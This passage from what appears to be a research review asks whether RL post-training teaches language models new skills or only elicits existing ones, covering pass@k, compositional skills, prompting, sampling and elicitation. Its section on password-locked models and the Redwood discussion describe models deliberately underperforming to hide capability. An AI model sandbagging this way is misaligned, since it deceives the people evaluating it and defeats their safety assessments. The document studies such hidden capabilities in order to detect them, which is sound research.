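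This result reconciles many of the conflicting findings. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while ProRL's clearest gains came from unusual puzzles. Training length alone does not explain the difference. In one run, Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5B model as it kept training on the same kind of problem. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad benchmark questions it could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61, while the number it could newly solve fell from 13 to 5.

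The gains that Zhang and colleagues report refute a ceiling claim at k = 128, but not one at a much larger k. The controlled data also give a reason to expect the failures, since the model had seen little or nothing of the task.

### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

Distillation avoids the problem of missing evidence because the model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same base model after training on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly higher at every k they tested. This refutes the claim that no post-training can exceed the base model's ceiling at those sample counts, but it doesn't test the narrower claim that RLVR can't.

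In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO. On the three largest benchmarks combined, at 256 samples per question, supervised fine-tuning gained 92 questions and lost 45 relative to the base model, while DAPO gained 43 and lost 107. Some of these changes will be due to chance, but chance would affect both methods. A net gain was evidently possible with this model and dataset, but DAPO did not achieve one.

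In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They drew 256 samples per training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. They then trained the weaker model on these solutions before continuing with GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times, choosing new problems each time.

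Average pass@256 across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rose by 9.8 points after the curriculum, but fell by 0.5 points after ordinary RLVR. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed on 538 test problems. After the curriculum, the trained models solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the base models had solved, an imbalance that is hard to attribute to chance.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because some starting scores look far too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one sample and 17% with 256. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 53% per sample for an older 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, allowing it up to 32,768 tokens per response. The settings in the curriculum study may have cut off long solutions or otherwise lowered the model's scores. If so, part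 of the gain came from adapting to those settings, which most people would call elicitation.

Ordinary RLVR had very uneven effects in the same study. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18 points. The Qwen3-8B gain is evidence against a ceiling at 256 samples even for RLVR without a teacher, subject to the same doubts about the settings. Cai and colleagues' main result applies to RLVR combined with a few dozen solutions from a stronger model. It refutes a ceiling at k = 256 for that combination, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning alone would have found the missing solutions.

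### Small models and short runs

The language models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which made RLVR widely known in January 2025, has 671 billion, and the leading developers do not publish the sizes of their current models. The training runs were also small. In the 450-step experiment by Yue and colleagues, the model wrote about 460,000 single-turn responses to 2,000 problems, without using tools. Frontier developers use far more computation and also train models on long tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again. None of the studies above measured pass@k at large k before and after such a run.

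The result of such a measurement is hard to predict. A stronger base model solves more problems by repeated sampling, which leaves fewer for training to add, but it also succeeds occasionally on harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to build on. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 1.5B models lost 6% to 7% of the questions they had been able to solve, the two text-only 7B models lost 2% to 3%, and the 14B models lost about 1%. OVR-7B, which also handles images, lost 0.5%. But these models differ in their starting points, training data and recipes, so the trend may have little to do with size.

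## Does a model have a skill if it has only the parts?

A model may fail on a long problem in hundreds of samples even though it can often carry out each step of the solution. If the solution has N independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability r, it completes the whole solution with probability rᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls this the multiplicative barrier. With five steps and r = 0.3, the model solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises r to 0.7, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Making each step about 2.3 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the complete solution about 69 times as likely.

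| Success per step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 34.9% |

The rise from 0.24% to 16.8% crosses both of the paper's cutoffs. Training that only improves the individual steps can therefore change the five-step problem from "absent" to "present", even if the training data contain no five-step problems.

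### When the product rule fails

The rule assumes that success at one step does not depend on success at the others, but it often does. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made errors in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after an error. The exact calculation multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right given that all earlier steps were right, so only the 3.1% error rate is relevant to a flawless solution.

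If success on one step is strongly correlated with success on the others, multiplying the steps' success rates can greatly underestimate how often a model solves the whole problem. Suppose a model understands the notation of a five-step problem in 30% of its samples, and gets every step right in those samples and every step wrong in the rest. Each step succeeds 30% of the time, and so does the whole solution, but multiplying the five rates gives 0.24%.

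The product also underestimates success if the model can correct itself, which is one reason *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline. If a model with r = 0.3 notices every error and retries the step once, its success per step rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Its success on five steps rises from 0.24% to 3.5%, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

In other cases the product is too high, because a model that can carry out each step on its own may fail to choose the right next step or pass on the result. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences transferred well to single operations, but the reverse transfer was poor.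 The gap was widest on a task that required merging results from separate branches. All the models were nearly perfect at the single operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those soon fell to almost zero as the problems got larger.

He and colleagues also prove that the failure rate on whole problems is at most C times the error rate on isolated steps. C measures how much more often a situation arises in whole solutions than in the single-step data, and it is at least as large as the number of steps. The theorem gives no guarantee if a whole solution involves a situation that never arises in single-step problems, such as a choice between two branches, so a model could get every isolated step right and still fail every whole problem.

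### Training on single operations only

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests the barrier with Algebrarium, a program that generates problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, which represent coded movements along a line, a simplified Enigma machine, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's Cube. In the Enigma system, the letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds the letters in matching positions, returning to A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C therefore gives B,D,B.

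The training set had 3,200 single-operation problems from each system. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps with GRPO, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 samples, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%.

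Chance cannot explain this, because a model with a true success rate of 12.5% on a problem would fail 128 times in a row only about four times in 100 million. The result refutes a ceiling defined by success within 128 samples, but the starting models might have solved many of the same problems with a few thousand samples. Most of the starting models were also instruction-tuned rather than base models. Since average reward started near zero and rose sharply, some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format.

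To test the product rule, the researchers measured each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the previous step. They then compared the product of the step success rates with the success rate on the whole problem. After training, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect linear relationship), so the product accounts for 48% to 92% of the variation in whole-problem success. The paper's statement that the steps "strictly" govern the result is too strong for the lower figure. A high correlation also doesn't show that the two rates are equal, since a model that always achieved half the predicted rate would have a correlation of 1.

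The training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had mastered, although they improved most on those they had been bad at. Qwen models mostly avoided such losses. The paper attributes the losses to the training objective, which rewards the average over all problems and does not protect any particular skill. Under the product rule, if a model has a 90% success rate on each of five steps and one rate falls to 45%, its success rate on the whole problem halves, from 59% to 30%.

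### Learning to compose functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated learning the parts from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so the model had to memorise what each name meant.

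Next they trained the model on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), still without definitions, and rewarded only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training. Accuracy on compositions of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on compositions of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had trained on no more than two at a time.

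Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect. It raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, so the product rule predicts 81% for two functions and 73% for three. Accuracy stayed below 25% for two and near zero for three, so the model lacked something needed to combine the functions it could apply individually.

Supervised training on the same two-function problems did little better. The model repeatedly generated solutions and trained on the correct ones, a method called rejection fine-tuning. It reached 15% on two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, while reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%. Yuan and colleagues also had another language model classify the errors on three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on compositions, more than half of the responses ignored the composition entirely. Afterwards none did,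 and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

The new ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string compositions raised this to 35% without further Countdown training, while a model without the basic skills failed completely. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on mathematics problems joined into chains. Training on chains of two raised a 4B model's accuracy on chains of three to 69%, compared with 40% after training on the original problems.

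It is less clear that the string model had never been able to compose functions. Its first training stage used about 116,000 solutions with one function each, which may have taught it to treat every problem as if it had only one. In that case, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the original Llama model already had. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

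### A model with known pretraining

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise a related objection to the string experiment: nobody can tell which compositions Llama had seen in pretraining. They therefore trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements, one after another. The later task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which were too few to write out every replacement on the harder problems.

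The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples per problem. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved some of them within 16 samples. It had learned to merge replacements, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also makes patterns common in failed solutions less likely.

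The length limit makes this result harder to interpret. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved the same problems one replacement at a time. Training would then have taught it shorter solutions to problems it could already solve.

When pretraining included a similar share of reducing steps but rarely placed them one after another, reinforcement learning did not produce the same shortcuts, so here too having the parts was not enough.

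### When reinforcement learning does not find the combination

Other experiments conflict with the string results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts. The model improved substantially if the earlier supervised data included chains of two, but not at all if the data included only unchained problems, even though it had the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models trained on two separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that required both.

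The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible compositions, and their model already solved a few percent of the longer ones, so training had successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on compositions of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. After supervised training on compositions raised accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning added 10 points. *Primitives and Paths* finds that models that reliably perform every step can fail to improve if training never samples a complete solution.

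### Partial rewards for problems the model never solves

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way past this obstacle for some problems. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player sorts robots that carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

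Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles within 128 samples per puzzle. If this covers all 100 test puzzles, that is 12,800 failures, which puts the average success probability below about 0.023%. At that rate, the model would be expected to solve at most 21% of the puzzles with 1,024 samples each. After training, it solved all of them. This is strong evidence against a ceiling at either 128 or 1,024 samples, at least when training starts from an instruction-tuned model.

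Ordinary RLVR made no progress because no program earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of unit tests that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Partial credit has a weakness here because a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which acceptance is correct.

They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The partial rewards had made complete solutions just common enough for training to reinforce them. At a success rate of 0.5%, for example, the 768 programs sampled in each step would include about four correct ones.

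Sun and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment the model discovered the key strategy. The multiplicative barrier could also explain it, since steady progress on several necessary steps can produce a sudden rise in complete solutions. The success rate alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Partial rewards did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of passed tests rose slightly, but no program passed them all. Training on easier puzzles could replace the partial rewards, but only if those puzzles required related skills. Practice with patterns of colours prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while equally difficult practice with colours as binary numbers did not.

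### A new skill or a more reliable one?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before, and they count reliable composition as one. On compositions of five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made the starting model's occasional solutions more frequent, we would expect the lead to shrink with more samples. Anyone assessing the starting model's safety or usefulness would also have concluded, after any practical number of samples, that it could not do the task.

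Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that reinforcement learning mostly refines patterns the model learned earlier. On this reading, a model whose success rate on every step rises from 0.3 to 0.7 has only become more reliable, and its chance of solving the whole problem is the product of its success rates on the steps. Li and Liu take a middle position. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but credit the whole system of rewards, search and new information, which fits the role of partial rewards in DELTA.

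Both sides can accept all of the measurements, because they disagree about the unit of skill. Training that raises r from 0.3 to 0.7 elicits a skill if the unit is a single step, but teaches one if the unit is a five-step problem. The ability to combine steps can also count as a skill, and the product rule helps to isolate it. In Algebrarium, success on whole problems rose together with success on the steps. In the string experiment, the model performed the steps almost perfectly but scored far below the predicted product until it trained on compositions, which shows that this training did more than make the steps reliable.

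If having the parts of a skill counted as having the skill, no evidence could refute the ceiling claim. Someone could always reply that combining two results is just another step, which the model could already carry out occasionally. Every computer program consists of primitive steps, and engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A model that can apply this rule and copy the result has all the parts of every finite computation. If the parts were enough, it could already play perfect chess and break any code, and the ceiling claim would be trivially true.

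Limiting the number of steps avoids this but only crudely measures what a model can combine. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models solving Countdown learned expressions that divide the work evenly between two halves before they learned long, lopsided ones, and that some lopsided forms remained difficult even at the same depth. A testable definition therefore has to specify which combinations count and require the model to produce them within a fixed budget. Otherwise the string model would get credit for three-function compositions it almost never solved, merely because it could apply each function on its own.

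## What can prompting and best-of-n sampling prove?

Most experiments so far gave the base model a bare question and counted its correct samples. A different prompt, or a rule for choosing among several samples, can get much better results from the same weights. Each such result sets a lower bound on what the model can do. If a base model solves 40% of a benchmark with one prompt and 70% with another, it can solve at least 70%, and the lower score shows only that the first prompt was worse.

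Let C be the set of prompts and selection rules that a definition allows. The model's skill on a task is its highest score under any member of C, so apart from chance, a score under one member can underestimate that skill but not overestimate it. If a fine-tuned model solves a problem that its base model failed, the result is an apparent counterexample to the ceiling claim. Finding a prompt in C with which the base model also solves the problem removes the counterexample, but a prompt that fails doesn't confirm it, because another member of C might succeed.

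Nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that deciding whether any text prompt of limited length makes a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete, even if the task is a single question. Good prompts may still be easy to find in practice, since the proof relies on specially constructed transformers, but no known method can efficiently show in every case that no such prompt exists. Researchers testing the ceiling claim therefore have to fix C in advance, for example as 50 prompts and a majority vote over 16 samples.

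### From solved examples to a single word

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared prompts that contained only an instruction (zero-shot), one solved example (one-shot), or as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. Changing the prompt thus raised the lower bound on GPT-3's capability on this task by 3.5 points, without any change to the weights.

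Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used this technique to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their prompt, URIAL, has 1,011 tokens. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers in the polite, list-heavy style of ChatGPT. They tested it on 1,000 instructions, and OpenAI models rated the responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety:

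| Base model | Plain template | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The same 1,011 tokens precede each of the thousand questions, so they can't contain the answers. The knowledge in the responses must come from the base model. The raters also scored style, which comes partly from the prompt. Lin and colleagues caution that mathematics and coding may still need fine-tuning.

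*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, which pairs each question with a follow-up. URIAL matched the official tuned versions on the first question only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used. It did much worse on the follow-up. The suggested explanation is that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, in which case the failure reflects the prompt more than the base models.

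Much shorter cues can work too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers found this opening without an answer key. They tested 20 likely openings and chose the one whose sampled answers agreed most. The cue also made responses longer, but it still helped when they cut all responses off at the same length.

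On harder problems, a cue recovers less of the gain from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Beginning every response with "Alright" raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the 19.3% of its RLVR-trained version. The remaining gap doesn't show that training taught the model new abilities, because with 256 samples per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%.

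### Choosing among n samples

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a selector returns one of them. The selector can be a vote for the most common answer, a reward model trained to score answers, or a checker such as an answer key.

A selector's accuracy can't exceed pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n samples is correct, because the selector must return one of those samples. A perfect checker reaches this limit because it finds a correct sample whenever there is one. The proof doesn't cover systems that read the samples and then write a new answer.

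Votes often fall well short of the limit, as Zhang and colleagues' results for the base model with 16 samples show:

| AIME year (30 problems each) | One sample | Vote over 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 2023 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| 2025 | 9.8% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

A vote succeeds if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of samples are correct and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote becomes almost certain to succeed as n grows. If one wrong answer instead appears in 40%, the vote becomes almost certain to fail, although pass@n approaches 100% in both cases.

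When a reward model selects the answer, drawing more samples can also lower accuracy. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) points out that a small sample may not include the correct answer, while a large one may include a wrong answer that scores higher. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this by comparing the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses. If the scores of incorrect responses vary widely enough, an incorrect response becomes more likely to score highest as n grows, so accuracy falls.

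Even a checker that never rejects a correct answer caps accuracy if it sometimes accepts wrong ones, a problem that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) discusses for unit tests. Suppose it accepts a share f of wrong answers. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p and f are both 1%, this is about 50%, and drawing more samples cannot raise it. A low best-of-n score may therefore reflect a poor selector or an n that is too small given what *The Coverage Principle* calls the model's coverage.

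A high score can also mislead, because the selector may contribute its own skill. Suppose a program answers every question with a random whole number from 2 to 99, and it is asked for a factor of 8,633, which is 89 × 97. One draw is correct about 2% of the time. If a selector divides 8,633 by each of 200 draws and keeps a number that leaves no remainder, the success rate rises to 98%. Picking one of the draws at random would leave the rate at 2%, so the combined system can factor the number only because the selector can divide.

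The same can happen inside a single answer. Zhang and colleagues generated answers with the base model, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the RLVR-trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. The inserted tokens were about 4% of the total and raised accuracy on the AIME problems to 18.4%, recovering 90% of the gain from training. When they instead began the responses with "Alright" and used the base model's own top choice at the later positions, accuracy was only 14.7%. The 18.4% is not a lower bound on the base model's skill, because it depended on tokens chosen by the trained model.

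### Power sampling

To credit a result to the base model alone, we should select answers using only that model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by favouring answers that have a high probability under the model. Its method aims to sample from a distribution proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the probability of a whole answer y and α = 4.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose there are four possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three begin with B and have 20% each. With α = 2, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so power sampling begins with A 57% of the time. At the corresponding temperature of 0.5, the first-token weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the model begins with A only 31% of the time, although A leads to the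 most likely answer.

Nobody can add up the weights of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution step by step. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides at random whether to keep the new version, favoring versions with a higher probability under the base model. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, this uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

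The table compares the results with those of GRPO, which trained the models on similar mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
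| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. Karan and Du's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been post-trained, so its results are not about a base model.

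Zhang and colleagues found smaller effects with newer models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR, compared with about 87% in Karan and Du's experiments. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which for Zhang and colleagues was sampling at a temperature of 0.6. When Karan and Du's results are measured from low-temperature sampling, power sampling still recovers 61% and 70% of the gain from GRPO. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling brought no consistent gain and raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

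In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) also dispute why the method works. They find that such samplers do not reach the intended distribution within realistic budgets, and that a simple best-of-n rule, which keeps the partial answers with the highest probability, largely reproduces the gains. The lower bound holds whichever explanation is correct, because both methods use only the base model's own probabilities.

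### When does a prompt teach?

A prompt can also supply a skill the model lacks. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words, they would accept an instruction to imitate a professional translator but not a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary.

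Solved examples fall between these extremes. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model can use examples to infer which concept from its pretraining applies. Suppose the model initially gives odds of 1 to 10,000 that the task is to spell words backwards, and each example is 1,000 times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. Two examples then raise the odds to 100 to 1. The examples help the model identify a task it already knows, so they would not work this way if it had never learned to spell backwards.

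Wang and colleagues provide causal evidence that prompts can locate learned behavior in this way. In a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts began with "Okay". They retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint on a smaller version of the data, with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When its responses had to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500. With the same opening, a model retrained on the unedited data scored 2.4% and tended to continue with text about actual chickens. The word "chicken" gives no mathematical help, so it must have triggered something the model learned from the data.

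Other prompts give the model a rule it could not have known. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with invented string functions, Llama could at first apply func_16 only because the prompt defined it. Its success showed that it could follow a definition, not that it already knew what func_16 meant.

A prompt that works on a few problems may just encode their answers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) finds that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt's performance on a sample of questions carries over to new ones if the sample is large compared with the prompt's length. Evaluators can therefore choose a prompt using one set of problems and report its score on another. This rules out memorised answers, but the score could still depend on a general method that the prompt explains.

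Fine-tuning can also bring out some abilities that no prompt can. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. After h heads and t tails, its best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). Suppose every coin now has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is 80%, but the model predicts 92%. A prompt of extra flips only changes h and t. If the prompt contains 50 heads and 50 tails, the model predicts 54% after the same ten heads. No choice of extra flips gives the right prediction for every sequence, but changing the weights can overcome this limit.

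*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* finds that the limit also holds for soft prompts, which are trained vectors instead of words. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise constructs a dataset that no trained prompt can make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights memorise.

Another proposed limit concerns attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes a result by Petrov and colleagues (2023) on prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input inside the model. Within one attention layer, these vectors can draw attention away from the input but cannot change how the remaining attention is divided among the input tokens. If two input tokens have attention scores of 3 and 1, the softmax function gives the first e² ≈ 7.4 times as much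 weight as the second, whatever the prefix. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes that this explains the method's poor results, because in its experiments prefixes considerably changed the attention pattern of real models and still performed badly.

If D(M) contains only what some prompt can bring out, the ceiling claim is therefore false for fine-tuning in at least some simple cases. These proofs concern small or specially constructed tasks, so they don't show how often the claim fails for large models.

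### Models with a known hidden skill

Researchers can measure how far a lower bound falls below a model's true skill only if they already know that skill. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The known skill is a model's accuracy with the password, which they then tried to recover without the password.

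Ordinary prompts reveal only the weaker model's level, so the bound they give is far too low. On multiple-choice questions, even a solved example in the prompt did not help, because the model had learned in training to answer badly despite it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred correct answers recovered most of this hidden skill. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough.

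The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on answers from the weaker Llama-7B did better than Llama-7B, but were often still far less accurate than they were with the password.

To train the locked model without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One version sampled and graded 32,000 answers over 50 rounds. It recovered most of the programming skill, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a model so weak that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

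A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove, so they also trained small transformers from scratch with the password in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

### When is failure evidence of absence?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as draw out one it already has. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence than a failed prompt that the model lacks the skill, but successful fine-tuning is weaker evidence than a successful prompt that the skill was there before.

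Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator must assume to treat a model's failure as an upper limit on its capability. When using prompts, the evaluator must know the ways a model might perform below its ability and have reason to think that none of them is happening. The most obvious risk with a base model is that it imitates what a typical person would write, but a model might also deliberately underperform or avoid harmful tasks.

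An evaluator who uses fine-tuning has to assume that the model also underperforms on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises this underperformance, and that training then removes it. Each assumption can fail. If an evaluator splits ten tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, training never corrects it. Training on human demonstrations can penalise the wrong behaviour, because a model's best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to imitate the humans might have made them worse.

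How much a failure proves depends on how reliably the method works when the skill is present. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 50% chance of having a skill, and the method brings out 90% of the skills that are present. If the method fails, that chance drops to 9%. If the method brings out only half of the skills that are present, a failure lowers the chance to 33%. Password-locked models offer a way to estimate how often the method works, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the rate may be lower for skills that are hidden naturally. The training that created the locks also reinforced the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out.

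## Is a skill present if it can be read from the model's activations?

Prompting and sampling both test a model by the text it writes. A model might also work out an answer that never appears in its output, so some researchers look for skills in its activations. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token by a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand. These numbers are the activations, and they change with the input, whereas the weights stay the same.

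A probe is a small model trained to read a stated piece of information from the activations. To find out whether a model represents the truth of statements, for example, researchers run it on a few thousand statements labelled true or false and store the activation vector h at the last token of each. A linear probe then estimates the probability that a statement is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

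Training adjusts the probe's weights w and its constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new statements. The term w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a linear probe can do very little calculation of its own.

Under this criterion, a model has latent knowledge of X if a probe recovers X from its activations but its outputs do not show it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares a probe's answers with the model's own on the same inputs, at several stages of OLMo 3's pretraining. The researchers inject one of nine sentences into the model's activations and train a linear probe to identify the sentence at a later layer. The model's answer is the label from 1 to 9 that it scores highest. If only the probe is right, the information was in the activations but the model did not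 report it.

### Why activations contain almost every answer

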